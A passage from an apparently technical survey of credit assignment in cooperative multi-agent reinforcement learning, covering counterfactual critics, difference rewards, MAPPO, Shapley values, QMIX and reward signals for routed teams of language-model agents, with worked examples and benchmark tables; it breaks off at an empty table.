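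Critic error is hard to notice because a critic can predict outcomes well and still assign the wrong credit. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) compared a critic's credit with measured credit in a simulated fire fought by eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft), each with 20 possible actions. The simulator could restore any moment, including its random numbers, so Moghaddasi could measure credit by replaying the rest of the episode with each alternative action.

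Four COMA-style critics explained 91% to 95% of the variance in the team's return, yet the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large. At earlier moments in the fire, with more replays to reduce measurement noise, it was 20 to 42 times too large. This can happen because most of the variance in returns has little to do with any one action. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, a critic that explains 91% of their variance still makes errors of about 3, which can obscure an action's true effect of 0.3. Subtracting the counterfactual baseline cancels only the errors common to all of an agent's actions.

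Advantages that are too large might do no harm by themselves, since the training algorithm rescales them in every batch. Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action for one critic, but even these were too few to check whether it ranked an agent's actions in the right order. However, the critics ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and so did untrained critics. This suggests that the trained critics had learned little about how one agent's contribution differs from another's.

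Training on the critic's credit did not improve the policies. Over eight runs per signal with the same learning algorithm, the average burn score (lower is better) was 26.6% for shared reward, 27.0% for the critic's credit, and 20.9% for difference rewards computed by replaying a single step. Half of the policies trained on the critic's credit had stopped changing because their action scores had passed a fixed limit, but removing the limit did not help. A trainer who can restart the environment from even a few saved moments should therefore check the critic's credit at those moments rather than rely on how well the critic predicts returns.

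### Differencing the reward instead of the critic

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that Q is the wrong thing to learn. Its training targets contain its own predictions, so they may be inaccurate, and they keep moving as the critic and the policies change. The immediate reward R(s, a) depends on just as many actions, but learning it is an ordinary regression problem with fixed targets. Their algorithm Dr.Reinforce uses the true reward function, while a second version, Dr.ReinforceR, trains a network R̂ on observed rewards and computes

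ΔR_i = r − Σ_b π_i(b | s) R̂(s, (b, a_−i))

at every step, where r is the reward the team actually received. The discounted sum of these differences over the rest of the episode then multiplies agent i's score. Because r is real and the network supplies only the baseline, an error in R̂ doesn't bias the update for a one-step decision.

Castellini and colleagues tested both versions on a 10 × 10 grid, with ten runs each. In one task, rovers had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. With three rovers, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned good policies, and Dr.ReinforceR matched the version with the true reward function. In larger teams, both did worse than that version, but Dr.ReinforceR still did better than COMA. In the other task, predators had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Dr.ReinforceR matched or nearly matched the version with the true reward function as the team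 grew, while COMA with five or eight predators did worse than agents that simply learned from the shared reward.

The prediction errors fit these results. On randomly chosen situations and actions, the reward network's errors stayed low for the predators but grew with the number of rovers. COMA's critic had larger errors in the rover task, even on situations its own policies had visited. However, Castellini and colleagues tuned the learning rates with three agents and kept them for larger teams, which may have hurt some methods more than others.

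More seriously, the method can miss delayed effects. Castellini and colleagues' proof that the subtraction never changes the average update assumes that the baseline is independent of the agent's action, which can fail over several steps. In the earlier door example, the reward arrives only when agent 2 walks through. Nothing agent 1 does at that step changes the reward, so agent 1 again gets no credit for opening the door. An accurate Q would credit agent 1, because it predicts all the reward that follows. The flaw probably mattered little for the rovers, whose reward depended on their distance from the landmarks and so changed immediately with each move. Differencing the reward suits such tasks but is risky when actions mainly prepare for later ones.

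A trainer can also learn a model that generates whole counterfactual outcomes. In the one-step test in *Look Back*, such a model did about as well as a real simulator, but errors cannot build up over a single step.

### Shared reward with a good value estimate

Later benchmarks raised the question of whether learned counterfactuals are worth the trouble. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, so it can reuse each batch of episodes several times. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) applied PPO to teams. In this version, called MAPPO, all agents share the team reward, and a central critic predicts the outcome from the situation without considering anyone's actions, so MAPPO does not isolate each agent's contribution.

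On most of 23 StarCraft maps, MAPPO did at least as well as QMix, a leading method that builds the team's value out of values for the individual agents. On a map where 27 agents faced 30 enemies, it won 94% of battles to QMix's 39%. Yu and colleagues did not test COMA themselves, but Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) compared it directly with MAPPO in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. They ran nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five runs each. Six of the tasks were simple matrix games, on which COMA and MAPPO mostly tied. MAPPO scored higher on all of the other 19. Some of the average returns were

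| Task | COMA | Central value critic without PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 4 robots, small grid | 1.2 | 32.5 | 49.4 |
| Foraging, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| StarCraft, map MMM2 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 17.8 |
| StarCraft, map 3s5z | 18.9 | 20.0 | 20.4 |

PPO cannot explain the whole gap, because the central value critic also beat COMA on all 19 tasks without PPO. That method is essentially the "central V" method that lost to COMA in the original StarCraft experiments. Poor tuning does not explain most of the gap either. The only StarCraft map where COMA was competitive, 3s5z, was the one Papoudakis and colleagues used for tuning, but COMA also did badly on the tuning tasks in the other three environments. They report that COMA's counterfactual advantage had very high variance. They suspect that in the warehouse, where rewards are rare, a critic that takes in every agent's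 observations and actions had too little to learn from.

MAPPO is therefore the sensible starting point for a new task, and a learned counterfactual should outperform it on that task before anyone relies on it. Results on other tasks are a poor guide, since *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) finds that many methods with leading results on StarCraft and simulated football can perform worse than standard ones on other cooperative tasks.

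### How much noise a better baseline can remove

In theory, COMA's baseline ought to help more as teams grow. Kuba and colleagues, whose bound on the noise from teammates grows with N − 1, also derived a bound for COMA. Its extra variance, again compared with an update that averages over the teammates' actions, is at most

(ε_i B)² / (1 − γ²)

where ε_i is the largest effect of agent i's own choice. The number of agents has disappeared. But the result assumes an exact critic, and the noise from agent i's own random choice remains, which can be large if a single action can rescue or ruin the team's work.

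Kuba and colleagues then found the baseline that minimizes this remaining noise. Like COMA's baseline, it averages Q over the agent's possible actions, but it weights each action by its probability times the squared length of its score. Rare actions have longer scores, so they count for more than in COMA's average. In their example, an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and Q-values 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7. The optimal weights are about 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43, which raises the baseline to about 43.7 and cuts the variance of the update from 1,015 to 673. With only two actions and an exact critic, the optimal baseline removes the agent's own noise completely.

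For agents with a short list of actions and a critic that already estimates Q, this improvement adds almost no computation. It helped COMA learn better policies on the three easy StarCraft maps where Kuba and colleagues tried it, and it raised a multi-agent PPO's win rate on one hard map from zero to 90%. But that PPO used a Q critic and omitted the usual method of estimating advantages, so ordinary MAPPO may gain less.

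*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju et al., 2018) gives reasons to be wary of such gains. It studies single agents with baselines that depend on the agent's own action. COMA's baseline doesn't depend on that action, but the paper's analysis of noise is useful for teams too. It divides the noise into three parts, which come from the situations the agent reaches, the action it chooses, and everything that follows. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the noise from the choice of action. When a simulated humanoid was trained with full returns, the noise from later events was much larger, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have made little difference. With a less noisy estimate of the advantage, a perfect baseline would have helped, but the learned ones did not.

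Earlier papers had nevertheless reported large improvements, so Tucker and colleagues examined their code. A baseline that depends on the agent's own action requires a correction term to keep the update unbiased. The code for one method, Q-Prop, rescaled the main term but not the correction. The resulting bias produced the method's improvement, and an unbiased version did no better than the standard algorithm. Another paper had reported reducing noise by up to a million times, but its comparison used a poorly trained value function, and an ordinary baseline achieved about the same reduction. Some code also fitted the baseline to the same episodes it then evaluated. A flexible network can memorize those outcomes and shrink every advantage estimate to zero.

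Anyone who adds a counterfactual baseline can make the same mistakes. The trainer should update the policy before fitting the critic to the new episodes, and should compare the counterfactual baseline with a well-trained value function, with everything else unchanged. Improving the value function may well help more than adding a counterfactual baseline. Tucker and colleagues got larger gains by having the value function account for the time left in an episode.

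### Why the sum fails for free-form text

COMA sums over every action the agent could have taken. A wildfire agent has 20 options, but a language model writing a 200-token message from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^1000 possible messages, and no critic can have an output for each one. Treating each token as a separate action would reduce the options to 100,000 per action, but the critic would still have to produce 20 million values per message. It would also be valuing individual tokens, while a teammate responds to the message as a whole.

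*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the sum over all actions with an average over K actions sampled from the agent's policy. This average is still a valid baseline if the samples are independent of the action taken, and the variance that sampling adds is proportional to 1/K. For text, though, the critic would have to evaluate complete messages that no agent sent, and it has no outcomes to learn from for those messages. *COSAC* (2026) sorts free-form outputs into a few categories, which someone has to design for each task.

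*The Trace Is the State* (2026) instead uses a saved conversation as a restart point. The trainer goes back to the text before a given message and runs the team again from there. This replaces the critic's estimates with real outcomes, but it requires simulation again, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* describes the naive version as too computationally demanding for long texts.

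## Dividing credit when actions interact

As the table-lifting example showed, an agent's difference reward depends on how many others are helping, so the rewards need not add up to the team's score. Suppose two programs try to fix a bug, and the team scores 1 if the bug disappears. If either program can fix it alone, each gets a difference reward of 0. If the fix requires both, each gets 1. The rewards therefore add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, although the team scores 1 in both.

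These credits correctly measure the effect of removing one program, but they don't help divide the score between the two.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide it. Imagine assembling the team one agent at a time, in random order, and crediting each agent with the change in the outcome when it joins. The Shapley value is an agent's average credit over all N! orders. Let v(S) be the value of a group S, meaning the outcome when only the agents in S take part, measured so that an empty group has value 0. Then agent i's Shapley value is

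φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The factor in the first brackets is the probability that exactly the agents in S join before agent i.

In the bug example, if either program is enough, the one that joins first gets the whole point, and if the fix takes both, the one that joins second gets it. Averaging over the two orders gives each program 1/2 in both cases. The same averaging gives 1/4 to each of four agents lifting a table that needs three, whereas the difference reward gave each of them 0.

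Now let agent 1 write a patch that agent 2 or agent 3 must test. The team scores 1 if agent 1 takes part with at least one tester, and 0 otherwise. There are six orders:

| Order of joining | Agent that raises the outcome to 1 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for agent 1 and 1/6 for each tester. Removing one agent at a time from the full team instead gives agent 1 a credit of 1 and each tester 0, because either tester can replace the other.

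The Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the value of the full team. Agents with identical effects get identical shares. An agent that never changes any group's value gets nothing. If the outcome is the sum of two scores, an agent's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each score.

### One number per agent is not enough

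The Shapley values in the example add up to the full team's score of 1, but the values for a smaller group do not add up to that group's score. The values for agents 1 and 2 total 5/6, although together they score 1. The values for the two testers total 1/3, although without a patch they score 0.

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that when agents interact, no set of numbers with one per agent can account for every group's value. Each number would have to equal the agent's value alone, because a group of one is also a group, and every larger group would have to be worth the sum of its members' values alone. This holds only if adding an agent always changes the outcome by the same amount, whoever else is present. When the bug fix requires both programs, each is worth 0 alone, so their numbers would have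 to add up to 0, but the pair is worth 1.

Ben-Gal and Tong therefore let an agent's contribution depend on who is already there. They ask only that the contributions along any order of joining add up to the value of the group assembled so far. This condition leaves exactly one possibility:

Δ_{i|S} = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

To see why, suppose we assemble S in any order and then add agent i. The contributions of the agents in S add up to v(S), and including agent i's brings the total to v(S ∪ {i}), so agent i's contribution must be v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). In the patch example, agent 2 contributes 1 if only agent 1 is present, and 0 if agent 3 is there too or agent 1 is missing. The Shapley value averages these contributions into one number, which doesn't show how they depend on who else is present. Removing an agent from the full team measures only its contribution when all the others are present.

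### Sharing the outcome and improving it

The difference rewards of 1, 0 and 0 in the patch example measure what would happen if one agent changed its behaviour now. The team would lose its whole reward without the patch, but none of it if only one tester were missing. The Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 divide the result among agents that have already acted. Training depends on the effect of a change, so using these shares instead can change an agent's behaviour in the wrong direction.

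Suppose agent 2's testing uses computing time worth 0.1, and agents 1 and 3 always do their parts. Agent 2's work is wasted and lowers the outcome from 1 to 0.9, so its difference reward for testing is −0.1. Its Shapley value is 1/6 − 1/10, or about +0.07, because in one of the six orders, it completes the task before the other tester arrives. Since its Shapley value for doing nothing is 0, a policy gradient trained on Shapley values would make the wasted work more likely.

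The error comes from judging agent 2 in teams that never occur, such as one without agent 3. Ben-Gal and Tong describe an alternative called retention, in which agents outside the group stay in the system and the trainer averages over the actions their current policies would take. If agent 2 tests half the time, the average outcome is 0.95, so its contribution is −0.05 when it tests and +0.05 when it does not. Since agents 1 and 3 each always take the same action, agent 2's contribution is the same for every group S, and the Shapley average now has the right sign. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that under retention every contribution is an unbiased signal, and so is any average whose weights add up to 1 and do not depend on the agent's action. When the trainer deletes agents instead, the guarantee covers only the removal of a single agent from the full team. Retention also works for a pipeline that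 would stop running if one agent were missing.

Economists faced a related problem in deciding how to pay teams. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied workers whose individual effort nobody can observe, so their pay can depend only on the team's total output. He showed that if the team divides all its output among its members, no way of dividing it can lead every member to choose the effort that is best for the team.

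The reason is that workers bear the burden of their own effort. With ten workers and equal shares, an hour of work that adds 1 to output brings the worker 0.1. If the worker needs at least 0.5 to make the hour worthwhile, they won't work it, even though the team would gain 0.5 overall. Each worker would make the right choice only if their pay rose by 1 whenever output rose by 1. Paying all ten workers this way would take 10, but there is only 1 to hand out.

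Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, notes that this short argument covers only smooth pay rules, and gives a proof for the rest. Since nobody knows who slacked off, any fall in output must cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each worker who might have caused it. The cuts must then add up to more than the fall in output, which is impossible if the team always pays out exactly what it produces.

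The team can solve the problem by giving up that rule. In one of Border's examples, every worker gets a fixed bonus if output reaches the target and nothing if it falls short. Each bonus exceeds the cost of that worker's effort, and the bonuses total less than the output. The result also depends on workers not minding risk. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) found that when they do mind, a contract that punishes all but one of them after a bad outcome can sometimes produce the best efforts while still paying out everything.

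Training has no such budget, because a reward is only a number that multiplies an agent's update, and giving it to one agent takes nothing from another. Shared reward gives G to each of N agents, for a total of N × G, and each still has the right incentive. Difference rewards can add up to more or less than G, as in the two versions of the bug example. An agent in training also isn't penalized for effort unless the trainer adds a penalty. If the reward has no other terms, giving each of ten agents G/10 only makes their updates ten times smaller.

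Holmstrom's problem recurs when a trainer divides the outcome G among the agents but penalizes each agent in full for its own tokens or tool calls. If ten agents share G equally, a call that raises G by 1 and carries a penalty of 0.5 changes the calling agent's reward by 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Giving each agent all of G, minus its own penalties, restores the incentive to make such calls.

### Estimating Shapley values

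Computing exact Shapley values for N agents requires the value of all 2^N possible groups. That means 8 groups for three agents, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. Difference rewards for twenty agents require only 21 evaluations.

Sampling makes the cost manageable:

1. Shuffle the agents into a random order.
2. Start with the empty group and add the agents one at a time, computing the group's value after each addition.
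3. Credit each agent with the change when it joined.
4. Repeat for M orders and average each agent's credits.

One order takes at most N + 1 evaluations and gives a credit to every agent. The credits from each order add up exactly to the full team's value, so the averages do too. The estimate is unbiased, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. In the patch example, agent 1's credit from a single order is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 0.47. Averaging over 100 orders reduces this to 0.05. For twenty agents, 100 orders take about 2,100 evaluations.

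Tossing a coin to decide whether each teammate is present gives a different measure, called the Banzhaf value. Coin tosses pick medium-sized groups too often, whereas a random order gives every group size the same chance. In the patch example, the Banzhaf value is 3/4 for agent 1 and 1/4 for each tester, for a total of 5/4.

Most real systems cannot run with an arbitrary group of agents, so researchers have also used learned models to divide credit. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a central critic on StarCraft II battles. To measure a group's contribution, they replaced its members' actions with a default, a vector of zeros, and recorded how far the critic's prediction fell. At every time step, they sampled five groups for each agent and averaged the change that agent made to each group's contribution. Each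 agent then learned to predict its own credit for each action and chose the action with the highest predicted credit.

On three easy maps their method won nearly every battle, as did QMIX. The harder maps, shown here with average win rates in percent, separated the methods:

| Battle | COMA | QMIX | Best of six earlier methods | Shapley credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 15 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
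| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 3 | 67 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

Li and colleagues attribute the poor result with the colossus to a simple winning tactic. Every unit should attack the enemy colossus first, so teamwork matters less. In the uneven battle, by contrast, the zealots have to draw fire to protect the stalkers.

This is plausible, but the experiments do not establish that Shapley averaging produced the gains. Li and colleagues used only the three easy maps to compare their method with a version that replaced one agent's action at a time. Averaging over groups helped on two of them and not on the third, though it made training steadier. SQDDPG, an earlier method based on Shapley values, won 2% or less of its games on each of the three hard maps.

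The rival methods may also have performed worse than they could have. Li and colleagues report a 3% win rate for COMA on the even battle of stalkers and zealots, where Papoudakis and colleagues had found it nearly level with MAPPO. Li and colleagues did not include MAPPO in their comparison. Their results are best read as an early sign that the idea can work.

More recent research applies Shapley values to other kinds of players. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses sampled alternative trajectories to divide an outcome among the successive actions of one trajectory. SHARP uses Shapley-based credit to train teams of language-model agents. Ben-Gal and Tong train a critic on ordinary episodes with a random selection of the agents' outputs hidden, so they don't have to run each group separately. With enough data and a flexible enough critic, its prediction for each group approaches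 that group's retention value.

### Learning a division of value

Value decomposition methods let the learning algorithm divide the credit. They use Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each available action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. A team has too many joint actions to compare one by one, so these methods compute the team's value from a separate value for each agent.

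Value-decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced, simply add the agents' values:

Q_tot = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_N(h_N, a_N)

As before, h_i is what agent i has observed and done. The agents have no individual rewards, so the trainer compares Q_tot with the shared reward plus the predicted value of what comes next, then adjusts all the agents' networks together to reduce the error. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value under its own network. Because Q_tot is the sum of these values, the agents' separate choices also maximize Q_tot.

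VDN requires that switching one agent's action change the team's value by the same amount whatever the other agents do. This is the no-interaction case again, applied to actions instead of groups.

The learned values also don't measure each agent's share of the outcome. Adding 5 to all of agent 1's values and subtracting 5 from all of agent 2's leaves every total unchanged, so the values only rank an agent's own actions. They can still help show which agent contributed. In the game Fetch, two agents carry items back to base for a shared reward. Sunehag and colleagues found that an agent's value rose sharply just before that agent delivered an item.

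VDN was designed partly to avoid what the VDN paper calls the lazy agent problem. When a single network controlled both agents, one agent sometimes learned a useful policy while the other did little. Once the first agent is competent, the second one's exploration mostly interferes with it and lowers the team reward, so the second learns to stop trying. The paper compares this to a soccer team rewarded for goals, in which the weaker player learns not to shoot.

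VDN did much better than centralized control or independent learners across seven two-player tasks, with ten runs each. But VDN agents with separate networks still suffered from laziness in a version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor. Agents that shared one network and were given their roles learned the task perfectly. However, sharing a network caused trouble in a game where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

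QMIX relaxes VDN's condition. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine the agents' values with a second network, which must satisfy

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

The mixing network uses only non-negative weights, so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value. Each agent can therefore still choose its best action separately. Other networks set those weights from the full state of the game, so the weights can change with the situation.

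A two-step game shows what the extra freedom is worth. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe game that always pays 7 and a second game with these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is to enter the second game and both play B. Switching to B adds 1 if the other agent plays A and 7 if it plays B, and a sum of separate values for each agent cannot represent this. The closest sum gives the best pair a value of 6.5 instead of 8. Rashid and colleagues found that VDN learned a value of 6.51 for that pair, chose the safe game and earned 7, while QMIX learned the correct values and earned 8.

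QMIX has a limit too, because a monotonic mix must rank an agent's actions in the same order whatever its teammates do. It cannot represent this table:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Action A is agent 1's best choice if agent 2 also plays A, and its worst choice otherwise. A monotonic fit that values the pair AA at 8 and all other pairs at −6 leads the agents to the right choice, with a squared error of 288. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) says the closest monotonic fit values AA at −12, so the agents settle for 0, but that fit's squared error is 400.

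Their conclusion does hold for harsher penalties. With a penalty of −20 instead of −12, the closest fit gives AA a value of −14.4, and the agents settle for 0 even with unlimited data. Training can also get stuck before it finds the closest fit. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a separate local optimum for each way of ranking the actions. In the original table, the local optimum that ranks A last gives AA a value of −8.

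*Weighted QMIX* gives less weight to errors on action pairs that do not look promising. If every pair except AA counts for a tenth as much, the closest fit to the harsher table gives AA a value of 8 and every other pair −10, so the agents correctly choose AA. Rashid and colleagues prove that a small enough weight always leads to the best joint action if the trainer knows the true values. In practice, a second, unrestricted critic has to estimate those values. With the weighting, agents learned a predator-prey task that ordinary QMIX could not solve.

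## Choosing a signal by its bias and its noise

Shared reward, exact difference rewards and exact counterfactual baselines all give the right update on average when agents act simultaneously, so the choice between them depends on how noisy they are and how much computation they need. Ben-Gal and Tong analyze this choice for a common arrangement of language models in which several agents answer the same question, a router picks one answer to deploy, and only that answer earns a reward. Each agent has to learn from that reward, even when the router picked another agent's answer.

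### Paying only the selected agent

A simple rule called winner-take-all gives the reward only to the agent whose answer the router picks. Suppose the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8 and agent 2 with probability 0.2, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. Without agent 1, the router would always pick agent 2's answer, so agent 1's contribution is the expected reward with both agents minus the reward for agent 2's answer.

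| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average shared reward | Average winner-take-all reward for agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution | Reward taken from agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Agent 1's winner-take-all reward always equals its contribution plus whatever it takes from agent 2. When both answers are right, agent 1 adds nothing but still earns 0.8.

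The same holds for the updates. Let p_j be the probability that the router picks agent j, and r_j the reward its answer would earn. The expected outcome is the sum of p_j × r_j over all the agents. Winner-take-all follows the gradient of agent i's own term and ignores the other terms, although agent i's answer can change them by changing the router's choice. Its bias is therefore

average winner-take-all update − true gradient = −∇_i E[ Σ_{j≠i} p_j r_j ]

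Winner-take-all reward can encourage an agent to act in ways that make the system less accurate. Suppose a router chooses between an agent and one competitor, which is right 80% of the time. The agent's plain answers are right 60% of the time, and the router picks them 50% of the time. Its more confident answers are right only 50% of the time, but the router picks them 90% of the time. Switching to confident answers raises the agent's reward from 0.30 to 0.45 but lowers the system's accuracy from 70% to 53%.

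The bias vanishes if the agent's answer doesn't affect its competitors' expected earnings. This happens when the router chooses without reading the answers, or when the competitors are always wrong and so have no earnings to lose. More generally, the bias vanishes when changes in the competitors' earnings are uncorrelated with the agent's score, the direction that makes its answer more likely.

Ben-Gal and Tong compared training on shared reward with winner-take-all in eight small simulated systems, each with three agents. On a scale from 0 for the starting policies to 1 for the best possible ones, shared reward averaged 0.99 and winner-take-all averaged 0.85. Winner-take-all scored lower in all eight systems.

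### Three sources of noise

Every unbiased signal has the same average update, so a contribution signal can beat shared reward only by being less noisy. Ben-Gal and Tong split the noise into three parts. Let Ḡ be the expected outcome once all the agents have answered, averaged over the router's choice. Many signals have the form Ḡ − b + e, where b is a baseline that ignores agent i's own answer and e is an error that averages zero. If w is the squared length of agent i's score, the variance of its update, summed over all parameters, is

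Var[score × (Ḡ − b*)] + E[w(b − b*)²] + E[w e²]

The best baseline b* is the average outcome given the other agents' answers, weighted by w, as in the optimal baseline of Kuba and colleagues. The first term is the noise that remains with b* and no error. The second term grows with the distance between the chosen baseline and b*. The third term is noise in the signal itself, such as the randomness of the router's draw or the error of an estimate.

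A small calculation shows how the terms trade off. Each agent has one parameter, as in the counting example, and is right half the time. The router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8 without reading the answers. Agent 1's mean update is 0.2 under every signal below. The irreducible term is zero because agent 1 has only two equally likely options.

| Signal for agent 1 | Baseline mismatch | Error | Total variance |
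|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward G | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.085 |
| G − 1/2 | 0.0025 | 0.020 | 0.0225 |
| G − agent 2's reward | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Exact contribution, Ḡ − agent 2's reward | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 |

The exact contribution has less than half the variance of raw shared reward, but almost twice that of shared reward with an ordinary constant baseline. Agent 2's answer normally counts for only a fifth of the outcome, so subtracting its whole reward removes too much. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* proves that subtracting the reward obtained without an agent lowers the noise if that reward is a better baseline than zero. Hardly anyone trains with a baseline of zero, so a fair test compares a contribution signal with shared reward that has a good baseline of its own.

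### How an unbiased correction can add noise

The calculation above assumes that the trainer knows what agent 2's answer would have earned. In a routed system the trainer grades only the deployed answer and has to estimate the rest. Ben-Gal and Tong's first estimate starts with a model's prediction m_j for each answer and corrects it whenever the router deploys that answer:

estimate of r_j = m_j + (1 if the router picked j, otherwise 0) × (G − m_j) / p_j

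Dividing by p_j, known as a propensity correction, corrects for how rarely the trainer sees that agent's reward. The estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, but it gets noisier when the router rarely picks an answer. Suppose an answer is right and the model predicts 0.5. If the router picks it one time in five, the estimate is 3 when it does and 0.5 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1. If the router picks it one time in a hundred, the estimate is occasionally 50.5, and the standard deviation is about 5.

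Agent i's contribution is a comparison between the full pool and the pool without agent i. For the full pool, each agent j's estimate has weight p_j, which cancels the division by p_j. For the smaller pool, the weight is the probability that the router would pick agent j from that pool, which can be far larger than p_j when the router strongly prefers agent i.

Ben-Gal and Tong measured the effect with three copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, answering grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each copy was an agent with its own role and its own small set of trainable weights, and gave four answers per problem. The researchers subtracted from each signal the mean of the agent's other three signals on the same problem, so shared reward had a sensible baseline too. They then used identical rollouts to compute a noise ratio, the mean squared update under a signal divided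 by the mean squared update under shared reward. They measured three separately trained teams, each on three lists of 256 problems.

| Signal | Unbiased? | Noise ratio after 25 updates | After 150 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution, with every answer graded | Yes | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Propensity-corrected estimate, learned model | Yes | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Propensity-corrected estimate, agreement model | Yes | 0.72 | 5.45 |
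| Hybrid | Yes | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Winner-take-all | No | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The propensity-corrected estimate was almost twice as noisy as shared reward early on and 15 times as noisy later, even though it is an unbiased estimate of a contribution that is less noisy than shared reward. The noise grew because the router became more confident as it learned, so the estimate divided by some very small probabilities. For the agent the router picked most often, the estimate became 38.8 times as noisy as shared reward. By then, even the exact contribution was barely less noisy than shared reward for that agent, with a ratio of 0.98, which is consistent with the small calculation above.

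The agreement model predicts an answer's reward from the share of other answers to the same problem that reach the same final number. It needs no training and made the estimate less noisy, but the division still caused problems later.

The hybrid signal keeps the correction only where the division cancels. It takes the actual reward, subtracts the prediction for the deployed answer, and adds the router's average prediction over all the answers. These two adjustments remove much of the noise from the router's random choice. The signal then subtracts the predicted outcome without agent i, using predictions that ignore agent i's answers. The result is no longer an unbiased estimate of agent i's contribution, but the update it produces is still correct on average. It therefore suits a trainer who only wants to improve the team, but not one who wants to report how much each agent contributed.

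The hybrid's ratio also depends on the prediction model. It was 0.73 overall with agreement among eleven other answers, 1.09 with agreement among only two, and 1.10 with the router's learned model.

### Training with three agents and with nine

A less noisy signal should allow a larger learning rate. For plain gradient steps on a smooth objective, the largest learning rate that still guarantees improvement on average is inversely proportional to the mean squared update. A signal with half the mean squared update therefore allows twice the learning rate.

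The choice of signal made no visible difference in the first training test. Ben-Gal and Tong trained teams of three agents for 500 updates, with seven runs per signal. Average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.4 with the propensity-corrected estimate and 3.3 with the hybrid. These differences were well within the variation between runs. In one hybrid run, an agent's accuracy fell from 54% to 22% over the second half of training. All four predictions they had made about training failed. With three agents, shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid, so there was little to gain from reducing the noise.

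The gap widens in larger teams because shared reward adds more random variation from teammates to each agent's signal. With a router that picked at random, the noise ratio of the propensity-corrected estimate with the agreement model fell from 0.41 with three agents to 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine. The estimate works well with this router because no probability gets very small. With nine agents, every p_j is 1/9, rising only to 1/8 when one agent leaves the pool.

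Ben-Gal and Tong therefore ran a second test with nine agents and a random router, and fixed the design and predictions beforehand. Each team had three untrained agents and six trained ones, split into two roles of three identical copies. Within each role, one copy learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the contribution estimate, with the signals assigned at random. The three copies saw the same problems, deployed answers and rewards, so the team's luck affected them all equally. The table shows the average change in accuracy after 500 updates, in percentage points. It also shows how many copies collapsed, meaning they finished more than five points below their starting accuracy.

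| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
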